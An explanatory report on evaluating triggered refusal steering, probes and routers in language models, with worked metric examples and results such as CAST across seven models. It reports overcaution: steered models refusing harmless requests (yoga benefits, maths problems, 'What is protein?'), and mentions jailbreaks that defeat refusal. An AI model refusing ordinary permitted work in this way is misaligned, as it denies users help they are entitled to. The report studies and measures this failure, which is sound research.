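# Evaluating conditional and triggered interventions in language models: steering, refusal and routing

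## What a conditional intervention is and what has to be tested

A conditional intervention changes a language model's behaviour on only some inputs. For instance, a chatbot's operator may want it to refuse to help with a cyberattack without becoming more reluctant to explain how a firewall works. Retraining can achieve this, but the methods described here leave the model's weights unchanged and act while it runs. They alter its internal activations, replace its output, or send the request to a different model.

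Such a system uses a *detector* to score how much each input seems to need the intervention, and it intervenes if the score passes a threshold. The detector and threshold together form the *trigger*, which many papers call a gate. (In AI security, "trigger" often means the secret phrase that sets off hidden behaviour in a backdoored model, but this report doesn't use it that way.) The *intervention* is whatever the system does once the trigger fires.

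### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to the overview of models in Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Each layer computes an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately, and adds both to the running state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step for layer ℓ as

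h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

The running state is also called the "residual stream" because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model rescales the state and multiplies it by a large matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each possible next token, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

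A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that works on these hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples so that, for example, harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. A prompt has one hidden state per token, so they also need a rule for combining the tokens' scores, and the simplest is to average them. Probes add almost no computation, since the model computes the hidden states anyway, which makes them attractive for large services. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic system in which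 a linear probe screens all traffic for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Steering changes the hidden state where a probe only measures it. The basic operation is

h' = h + αv

where v is the *steering vector*, a list of numbers as long as h, and α sets the strength. To get v, researchers commonly run the model on examples of the behaviour they want and of the behaviour they want to avoid, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, use this recipe to reduce toxic output.

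The effect of adding αv to a model's hidden state is easiest to see at the last layer. Ignoring the rescaling, the score of a candidate token is u·h, where u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and h is the final state, so adding αv changes the score by α(u·v). If v points in much the same direction as the row for "Sorry", the reply becomes more likely to begin with "Sorry". Most interventions act on middle layers, however. The later layers then also respond to the shifted state, so this formula no longer gives the full effect and researchers have to measure it. They have used the technique to make models give shorter answers, use more emoji or refuse more often, but too large an α makes the text incoherent.

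Detecting a property in a hidden state does not guarantee a good vector for producing it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared sources for steering vectors in three open models, searching each time for the best layer and strength. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded about 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour succeeded only about 20% of the time.

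### Adding the condition

Plain steering acts on every input, wanted or not. When Lee and colleagues added a *refusal direction*, a steering vector that makes refusal more likely, to a small Qwen model, it declined even to name two countries that use the euro. The conditional form puts a switch in front of the vector:

h' = h + g(x)·αv, with g(x) = 1 if s(x) > θ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise

Here x is the input, s(x) is the detector's score and θ is the threshold. Conditional activation steering, the method of Lee and colleagues, has this on-off form. Fereidouni and colleagues generalize it by letting g take any value between 0 and 1, so that a probe's output scales the push. Setting g to 1 everywhere gives plain steering, which can also serve as an *always-on arm*, a test run with the trigger removed.

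In some designs, detecting the relevant input is only the first of several checks. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first decides whether the input concerns shutting the model down. If an intervention is warranted, the system tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest one that meets its conditions for a changed response.

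A router between models has the same structure, with a choice of model in place of the added vector:

response = B(x) if s(x) > θ, and A(x) otherwise

*RouteLLM* (2024) defines a router of this kind for saving money. Its detector estimates the probability that a strong, expensive model would give a better answer than a weak, cheap one, and the query goes to the strong model when that probability reaches a threshold. The paper writes this threshold as α, which is unrelated to steering strength. Routers can also be used for safety, usually by sending flagged requests to the less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a newsletter article from June 2026, describes how Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the first days after the launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger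 this switch.

### Ten prompts, scored by hand

Suppose an operator wants a model to refuse requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The table lists ten prompts, ordered by their scores from a hypothetical detector.

| Prompt | Needs the intervention? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | yes | 0.91 |
| Get into my neighbour's router | yes | 0.84 |
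| Explain how a well-known data breach happened | no | 0.77 |
| Get past the login page of someone else's shop | yes | 0.62 |
| Check my own code for security holes | no | 0.55 |
| Write a story that contains a usable phishing kit | yes | 0.48 |
| Set up a firewall at home | no | 0.40 |
| Fix a bug in a sorting function | no | 0.31 |
| Translate an email into Spanish | no | 0.22 |
| Suggest a soup for tonight | no | 0.09 |

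With the threshold at 0.60, the trigger fires on the top four of the ten prompts, so its *firing rate* on this set is 40%. *Recall* is the firing rate among inputs that need the intervention, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the firing rate among inputs that do not need it, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. Together, recall and the false-positive rate make up the *operating point*, which changes with the threshold. At 0.45, the trigger also fires on the phishing story, which raises recall to 100%, and on the request to check one's own code, which doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. At 0.80, there are no false positives, but the trigger misses half the harmful requests.

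*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input needing the intervention scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) calls this the standard interpretation. Here, pairing each of the four harmful prompts with each of the six harmless ones gives 24 pairs. The password thief and the router request outscore all six harmless prompts, the login request outscores five and the phishing story outscores four. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair.

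A detector with an AUROC of 0.875 ranks inputs fairly well, but if the threshold is set at 0.95 and every input scores lower, the trigger never fires. Recall is then zero, although the AUROC is still 0.875.

### Which inputs the numbers describe

Each of these figures is measured on a particular set of inputs. The *calibration set* is the labelled data developers use to choose the threshold. The *held-out set* consists of test inputs they did not use for fitting, though these often come from the same source as the fitting data and closely resemble it. The *deployment distribution* is the range of inputs the system receives in real use, including kinds that nobody thought to collect.

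A threshold that suits one of these may not suit another. Flach and colleagues note that the best threshold on validation data can be the wrong one on test data. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on a calibration set of short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and then deliberately tested on other kinds of data. Their simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks. At the same threshold, it missed 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code.

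Dilution is the likely reason. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/9,000 of the average, so it barely changes the score. The probe's false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was only 0.5%, so the trigger would have seemed to work very well to anyone who looked at that figure alone.

Real traffic is the best place to measure a firing rate, but it is unlabeled. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran their final system on production traffic in "shadow" mode, where its verdicts had no effect on users, and it flagged 0.05%. This is good evidence that the system would rarely bother ordinary users. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged conversations should have been flagged. To test recall, the developers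 paid people to attack the system.

### Three questions for an evaluator

Does the trigger fire on the right inputs? Does the intervention work when it fires? Does the whole system help in use? An evaluator has to answer these separately, and a formula from Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, makes the reason visible. Sethi studied controllers that replace a model's answer when a confidence score is low, and split the resulting change in accuracy into answers repaired minus answers spoiled. In terms of recall and false-positive rate, the change in the share of acceptable responses is

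Δ = p·R·r − (1 − p)·F·d

where p is the share of inputs that need the intervention, R is recall and F the false-positive rate. The intervention itself enters through r, the share of rightly caught inputs on which it repairs the response, and d, the share of false positives on which it spoils a good one.

At the threshold of 0.60, the intervention reaches three of the four harmful prompts and one of the six harmless ones, the question about the data breach. Suppose the unmodified model complies with all four harmful requests and answers the other six prompts well, and the intervention produces a refusal on two of the three harmful prompts it reaches and on the data breach question. Then Δ = 0.4 × 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.6 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Two responses improve and one gets worse, a net gain of one response in ten.

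If the same system is used in a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, about 5 of 10,000 responses improve and about 1,665 get worse, even though the trigger and intervention are unchanged. An operator may well decide that one prevented attack outweighs many needless refusals, and should then weight the two terms accordingly. That judgement depends on how the system is used and can't be made by testing the detector.

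The formula also shows that good detection is not enough, because if r is zero, the gain is zero however high the recall. Sethi found something close to this in a small Qwen model. A check on the model's answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.990, but every task had the same outcome as without the check, and the run used 4.32 times as many model calls.

An evaluator also cannot measure the parts separately and multiply the results. An always-on arm gives the repair rate over all inputs that need the intervention, whereas r is the rate over only those the trigger catches. The two rates will differ if the detector catches blunt requests but misses disguised ones, and blunt requests are also easier to turn into refusals. The combined system therefore needs its own test, on traffic like that of its intended use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical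 decisions* (2024) similarly separates a model's ability to rank patients by risk from its clinical utility, which is whether it leads to better decisions on average.

A trigger that never fires, with R and F both at zero, is the most awkward case for an evaluator. Every response is then the same as the unmodified model's. Tests for side effects measure needless refusals, lost accuracy or worse prose relative to that model, so the system passes them all.

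A trigger can also have zero recall and still produce false positives. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports a trigger that fired on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed it but on about 7% of ordinary ones. In either case, a test of benefits can mislead, because "no improvement" can be mistaken for evidence that the intervention doesn't work when it never ran where it was needed. In one of Sethi's comparisons, on 60 school-level arithmetic problems, the checking methods replaced no answers, so the comparison could not test them. Sethi therefore reports each outcome together with how often the mechanism intervened.

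## Building a trigger that turns refusal on for chosen inputs

To make a model refuse chosen inputs, a developer first needs a vector that produces refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described the method that much later work builds on. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's request and the model's reply. The refusal direction r is the average hidden state for the harmful instructions minus the average for the harmless ones.

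Each combination of layer and token position gives a different r, so the researchers tested every candidate on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the most effective one. They then added r to the hidden states while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, and the models refused these instructions too. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous". The direction was sufficient to produce refusal, and it also turned out to be necessary for it.

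Later work has found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent instead of averaging to find directions. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, in which any mixture of the basis vectors with non-negative weights controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

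When Joad and colleagues added any of 11 directions at increasing strength, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, along nearly the same curve for each direction. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues got a better trade-off from optimized directions than from a difference of averages, so the direction matters somewhat. But a system that must refuse some requests and answer others will have to get most of its selectivity from the trigger.

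Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, made a different correction. They argue that a direction is not enough to say how strongly a hidden state expresses refusal, because typical states lie far from zero and zero does not mean "no refusal". One also needs a reference point h₀:

amount of refusal in h = r·(h − h₀) / |r|²

The same issue comes up again when a direction serves as a detector.

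### One vector to act, another to decide when

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, uses separate vectors to detect chosen inputs and to produce refusal. The *behaviour vector* v is a refusal direction. The *condition vector* c represents a class of inputs, such as harmful requests. The system compares hidden states with c but never adds c to them.

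To get v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 pairs of reply openings to make 10,000 pairs of texts. In one pair, "Explain dark matter" is followed by either "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me". They averaged the hidden states over the opening alone. Because both texts in a pair contain the same instruction, the difference between their hidden states should reflect little besides refusal, whereas a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may also reflect how harmful the topic is.

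Models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a separate direction for each. They found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) has stopped it from refusing. A trigger that detects harmfulness could therefore turn refusal on when the model's own refusal has failed.

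The condition vector needs examples that differ in the prompt itself. Lee and colleagues started from Sorry-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests in 45 categories. They had another language model write 90 new harmful prompts for each category, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. This time they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt.

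The remaining steps are the same for both vectors. At each layer, they subtract the overall average μ of the two classes from every state, and then take the first principal component of the result, the direction along which the centred points vary most:

μ = (mean h⁺ + mean h⁻) / 2

c = first principal component of all the h⁺ − μ and h⁻ − μ

If the two classes form well-separated clusters, this direction is roughly the difference between their averages. But principal component analysis captures variation of any kind, so if the prompts differ more in length or format than in harmfulness, the component may follow length or format. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all the tokens of longer prompts could introduce a length bias. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) rebuilt CAST and centred each pair of texts on its own midpoint, which cancels whatever the two texts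 have in common.

### Scoring a prompt

When a prompt arrives, the system takes the hidden state h at one chosen layer and finds its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. The score is the cosine similarity between the state and its projection:

s = sim(h, proj_c h), with proj_c h = (c·h / c·c) c

Writing out the cosine simplifies this to

s = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

which is the ordinary cosine between h and c with its sign removed. For example, if c = (1, 0), the states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 3/5 = 0.6, although they lie on opposite sides. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a tanh function, which leaves small values almost unchanged.)

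One might expect harmful prompts to score high on a vector built to recognise them. In some models they score low, and the reference point explains how this can happen. The product in the numerator splits into two terms:

c·h = c·μ + c·(h − μ)

The second term separates the classes, since c came from centred data. The first term is the same for every prompt and may be much larger. Suppose c has length 1, every h has length 100, and c·μ is 5. Suppose also that harmful prompts lie 1 below the average along c and harmless ones 1 above it. Harmful prompts then score 0.04 and harmless ones 0.06, so the trigger has to fire on low scores. With a different μ, harmful prompts could score higher than harmless ones, and the trigger would have to fire on high scores.

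This is why CAST also searches over the direction of the comparison. Of the seven models in which Lee and colleagues tested refusal of harmful prompts, four needed a trigger that fires above the threshold and three needed one that fires below it. One of the three is Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, whose trigger fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. (The general rule s(x) > θ still covers this case if the detector's score is minus the similarity.) The system then adds the refusal vectors at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7. It checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and a trigger that has fired stays on for the whole reply.

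The software makes it easy to get the direction of the comparison wrong. *CAST*, a worked example by Lee, Padhi and colleagues on an IBM site, makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions using a threshold of 0.038 at layer 7 and the comparison option "larger". Here "larger" means that the threshold is larger than the similarity, so the trigger fires when the similarity is below 0.038. A developer who read the option the other way would get a model that answers legal questions but refuses other requests, such as writing a story about a cat.

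The printed scores in that example also show that the margin around the threshold can be small. The four legal prompts scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and the four ordinary prompts scored between 0.039 and 0.042. All eight decisions were correct, but three of the ordinary prompts exceeded the threshold by less than 0.002.

### Choosing the layer, threshold and direction

Lee and colleagues choose all three settings by grid search, which means trying every combination in a given range and keeping the best. They limit the search to the first half of the model's layers. The code runs each labelled prompt through the model, stores its similarity at every layer, and then computes an F1 score for each combination. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and *precision*, the share of the inputs setting off the trigger that really need the intervention:

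F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the ten hypothetical cyberattack prompts, a threshold of 0.60 gives a precision and a recall of 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. At 0.80, precision is 1 but recall is only 1/2, and F1 falls to 0.67. At 0.45, recall is 1 and precision is 4/6, so F1 is 0.80, the highest for any threshold on this set. A search that maximizes F1 would therefore select 0.45, which would trigger needless interventions on two of the six harmless prompts. An operator who wanted to give false positives more weight than F1 does would have to choose the threshold differently.

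A trigger can also have a fairly high F1 without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmful, a trigger that fires on every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The best setting in IBM's legal example had an F1 of 0.829, against a baseline of about 0.67 if the classes there were balanced.

The search range also matters. Lee and colleagues found useful thresholds between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr, another small open model. A developer who reused the Hermes range for Zephyr could get a trigger that fires on nearly every input or almost none, depending on whether it fires above or below the threshold. Canesse and colleagues avoided this by searching from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.

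More examples of the same kind do not necessarily help. Performance levelled off fairly early as Lee and colleagues added fitting data. They suggest that performance depends more on whether the model represents the concept at all, and on how well the chosen examples capture it, than on the number of examples.

They also picked the settings on the same prompts they had used to extract the condition vector. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal that uses CAST as a baseline, does the same, choosing the configuration with the highest F1 on the training set. The winning F1 is therefore optimistic, because the search picks whichever combination happened to suit those prompts best.

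### Combining and reversing conditions

A developer may want a model to refuse several kinds of request without treating them all as one class. CAST allows this by giving each class its own condition vector, layer and threshold, and joining the checks with "or":

g = 1 if the hate speech condition or the legal advice condition is met, and g = 0 otherwise

In Hermes 2 Pro, the check for hate speech runs at layer 7 and the check for legal opinions runs at layer 4. One triggers when its value is above a threshold, the other when its value is below one. The refusal vector is added if either check triggers.

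Joining conditions in this way can only add to the inputs on which the system fires. Recall may rise, but false positives accumulate too. If each of five conditions fires on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined trigger fires on between 2% and 10% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Testing the five conditions separately won't show where in that range the combined rate falls.

Reversing the comparison makes the trigger fire on exactly the inputs it previously ignored. Lee and colleagues use this to confine a model to one subject. They build a condition for health questions and reverse it, so the model refuses everything that does not look like a health question. The reversal also swaps the false positive and false negative rates. If the original trigger fires on 80% of health questions and 5% of other prompts, the reversed one fires on 20% of health questions and 95% of other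 prompts. The model then refuses legitimate users whose health questions the original trigger missed without harm.

To test conditions of this kind, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts so that each touched on sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health. The rewrites kept the first word and approximate length of the original, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the form of a prompt. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". For each subject, they contrasted its 700 prompts with the 3,500 from the other five groups, including the unaltered Alpaca prompts.

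Models confined to one subject in this way also refused categories not used in the fitting, such as gambling and malware, because the reversed trigger only has to detect that a prompt is not about the permitted subject. The method worked better for subjects that were far in meaning from the others. For example, confining a model to hate speech made it refuse other requests more reliably than confining it to legal opinions did.

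### Results on seven models

The main test of CAST used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused when unmodified, with the refusal vector always on, and with the trigger controlling the vector.

| Model | Harmful: unmodified | Harmful: always on | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: unmodified | Harmless: always on | Harmless: conditional |
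|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

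With the triggered refusal vector, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Without the trigger, the same vector made the model refuse 91.8% of the harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues also tested two Llama models that Meta had trained for safety, which refused 76.2% and 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 2% to 3% of the harmless ones. On this test, a vector and a threshold brought Hermes to about the level of a safety-trained model. In a service where harmful requests are rare, though, the 2.4% of harmless requests that are refused could still outnumber the harmful ones.

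The always-on columns help explain the weaker results. Danube refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts with the vector always on, so much of its shortfall comes from the intervention, and a better trigger could not have raised its refusal rate much. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect refusal vector may fail to produce a refusal even when the condition is correctly met.

The refusal counts are somewhat noisy. A response counted as a refusal if a small classifier labelled it one, or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences". An answer that complied with a request but mentioned that the act was illegal would therefore count as a refusal. The same rule applied in all three conditions, so it probably distorts the individual refusal rates more than the differences between them.

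### From refusals back to firing rates

The table does not report how often the trigger fired. The model can refuse when the trigger hasn't fired and answer when it has. The three conditions together still limit what the firing rate could be, provided that the model is deterministic and the always-on run used the same vector at the same strength as the triggered run.

Of 450 harmful prompts, the unmodified Hermes 2 Pro refused 87, the always-on model refused 441 and the conditional system refused 375. The unmodified model would have refused at most 87 of those 375 prompts, so the trigger must have fired on at least 288. The conditional system did not refuse the other 75. The always-on vector failed on only 9 prompts, so the trigger must have stayed off for at least 66 of the 75 and fired on at most 384 prompts overall. The trigger's recall was therefore between 64% and 85%.

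By the same reasoning, the trigger's false-positive rate is between 1.4% and 10.6%, although the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 2.4%. The upper limit is high because the always-on vector failed to produce a refusal on 41 harmless prompts. If the trigger fired on those prompts, the refusal rate would not show it, even if the answers got worse.

For the larger Qwen model, the calculation gives little information about the trigger's recall. The model refused 363 harmful prompts unmodified, 380 with the vector always on and 390 under the trigger, which is compatible with any recall from 6% to 98%. Because the unmodified model already refused most of these prompts, a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the trigger works. An evaluator can easily measure recall directly by counting how many harmful prompts activate the trigger, since the IBM software prints the similarity and the trigger's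 decision for every prompt.

### How far the result carries over

The test prompts closely resembled the fitting data, although Lee and colleagues describe them as unseen. A model wrote the harmful fitting prompts from the Sorry-Bench originals, with instructions to keep the same category and a similar sentence format. There were also exactly nine times as many fitting prompts (4,050) as test prompts (450), so each harmful test prompt very probably had about nine reworded versions in the fitting set. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca, so a trigger could have done well just by distinguishing Sorry-Bench's style from Alpaca's.

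Canesse and colleagues set a harder test. For each of four small models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they then generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless near misses. Five of the near misses kept the structure of the request but gave it an innocent purpose, and the other five used the request's alarming words in an innocent question.

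In Llama 3.1 8B, CAST raised refusals of the harmful prompts and their variants from 31.2% to 81.5%, much as in the original study. But it also raised refusals of the near misses from 2.9% to 29.2%. These rose from 1.2% to 23.2% in Gemma 3 4B, and only from 0.8% to 8.6% in Mistral 7B. The increases occurred even though Canesse and colleagues tuned the trigger on prompts that included near misses of the same kinds. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by just 0.07 points in the Llama model, but MMLU is a poor test for this kind of error because exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

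A trigger can also fire on inputs that have nothing to do with harm. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that models under CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarities for these problems mostly fell below the threshold, on the side where the trigger fires, and the model refused to answer. This may be because the trigger uses the absolute cosine. A trigger that fires on low values fires on any state with little of c in it, and a maths problem may be as unlike an ordinary Alpaca instruction as a harmful request is. Canesse and colleagues found almost no loss on MMLU with the same Llama model. Each team chose its own fitting data and threshold, and the difference in results suggests that these choices matter a lot.

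*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which favours adjusting the strength of steering over switching it on and off, reports the opposite fault. In its experiments using CAST to reduce toxic output, the trigger often stayed off altogether, especially in the small Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the vector's strength then did little to reduce toxicity, because most responses never received the vector. The model's general abilities were unharmed, as expected when steering is seldom applied.

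## Choosing how strongly, where and when the intervention acts

The triggers described so far make one decision per prompt. When they fire, they add the same vector at the same strength throughout the reply, so a borderline prompt gets either the full intervention or none. Other designs adjust the strength to the input, change only some of the numbers in the hidden state, or decide again at every token.

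### One score, several doses

The earlier request for a story containing a usable phishing kit needs the intervention, and the hypothetical detector gave it a score of 0.48. Suppose full strength is α = 4. A hard switch applies a strength of 0 if its threshold is 0.60 and 4 if its threshold is 0.45. A scaled intervention multiplies full strength by the score, so it applies 0.48 × 4 = 1.92.

Suppose also that 0.48 is the average of the scores for five equal stretches of the text. The three stretches about the story score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the two about phishing score 0.95 each. If the detector scores each stretch separately, the intervention can act at a different strength on each.

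| Rule | Strength on each of the five stretches | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hard switch at 0.60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Hard switch at 0.45 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Scaled by the prompt's score | 1.92, 1.92, 1.92, 1.92, 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Separate switch for each stretch at 0.60 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 1.6 |
| Scaled by each stretch's score | 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 3.8, 3.8 | 1.92 |

The two scaled rules apply the same average strength, but their effects may differ. If the model refuses only when the strength reaches 3 somewhere in the text, a uniform strength of 1.92 across the whole text won't cause a refusal. If a request is harmful only as a whole and each stretch looks harmless, scoring each stretch separately will keep the strength low everywhere.

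### Scaling the strength to the input

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) fits a separate probe at each layer and uses its output to mix the original and steered states of each token:

h' = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h), with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

T can be any steering operation. If T adds αv, the result is the graded form of conditional steering, h' = h + g(h)·αv. The researchers fitted the probes on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence because they had no labels showing which words made a sentence toxic.

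The methods were compared by the lowest toxicity each could reach without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Unmodified Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a toxicity score of 25.5%. A constant steering vector lowered this to 13.7%, and scaling the same vector lowered it to 8.6%. In Gemma 2 2B the gain from scaling was smaller, from 4.5% to 3.5%.

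A probe that cannot separate toxic from harmless text will output about 0.5 for everything. The method then becomes plain steering at about half strength, which the paper describes as a safe fallback. Toxicity may still fall, so a toxicity score alone would not show that the system had stopped being selective.

A probe's confidence is also not the same as the strength an input needs. A detector may be certain that a jailbreak is harmful and still not indicate how hard the model must be pushed to refuse it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, therefore fitted strengths to measured needs. They steered harmful prompts at increasing strengths, recorded the strength at which the model refused, and related it to the prompt's position in the hidden space. They did the same for harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, recording how much steering it took to get an answer. The resulting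 update has two terms:

h' = h + λ_r·v_r + λ_c·v_c

λ_r = w_r·p_r + b_r, and λ_c = w_c·p_c + b_c

p_r is the prompt's position along a refusal direction, and p_c is its position along a direction from harmful to harmless prompts. Prompts further from refusal get a larger λ_r, and prompts that look more harmless get a larger λ_c. The formula for v_c makes it a multiple of the refusal direction, so the second term mainly cancels the first on harmless inputs.

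AdaSteer raised the average share of jailbreaks that Qwen 2.5 7B blocked across seven kinds of attack from 41% to 92%. Compliance with harmless prompts that sound alarming fell from 95.0% to 91.1%. Without its second, cancelling term, AdaSteer blocked 93% of attacks but compliance fell to 79.6%, so most of the selectivity came from that term.

### A map that nearly vanishes on ordinary inputs

*AlphaSteer* has no separate detector score. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

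h' = h + λΔh

The researchers want a matrix Δ such that Δh is close to zero when the hidden state h comes from a harmless prompt and close to the refusal direction r when it comes from a malicious one. They collect hidden states from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these states have almost no component. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, so Ph is nearly zero for these prompts. They then use regularised least squares to fit a second matrix M so that MPh ≈ r for malicious prompts, and set Δ = MP.

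Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that all the harmless states lie on the horizontal axis, at points such as (5, 0) and (8, 0), and a typical malicious state is (6, 2). P discards the first coordinate, and M turns a second coordinate of 2 into r. The harmless states receive nothing, and the malicious state receives r. A jailbreak at (6, 0.2) receives only r/10, which may be too little. A new kind of harmless prompt at (7, 1) receives r/2, because the constraint protects only directions like those in the harmless data.

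In Qwen 2.5 7B, AlphaSteer raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked from 21% to 97%, while the average score on four tests of ordinary use fell only from 77.6 to 75.9. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was weaker against attacks written in cipher, blocking only 63% of them, while adding the refusal vector to every input blocked them all. Since the vector worked when always on, the learned map probably steered too weakly on many of these prompts.

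The map Δ also has far more parameters than a probe, about 16.8 million per layer compared with 4,097 when the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* argues that this makes AlphaSteer prone to overfitting when there are few examples.

### Steering only some neurons

Even a well-timed intervention may change more of the hidden state than it needs to. Fereidouni and colleagues call each number in the hidden state a neuron, and their method, GAPS, adds two tests for every neuron:

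h' = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means neuron-by-neuron multiplication, and each m is a list of zeros and ones. The factor g(h) is an existing trigger, either the DSAS probe or CAST's on-off switch.

The *separability test*, m_sep, runs once, before deployment. It computes an AUROC for each neuron, using the neuron's value as the score, and keeps the neuron if the result is far enough from 0.5:

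|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀, with σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

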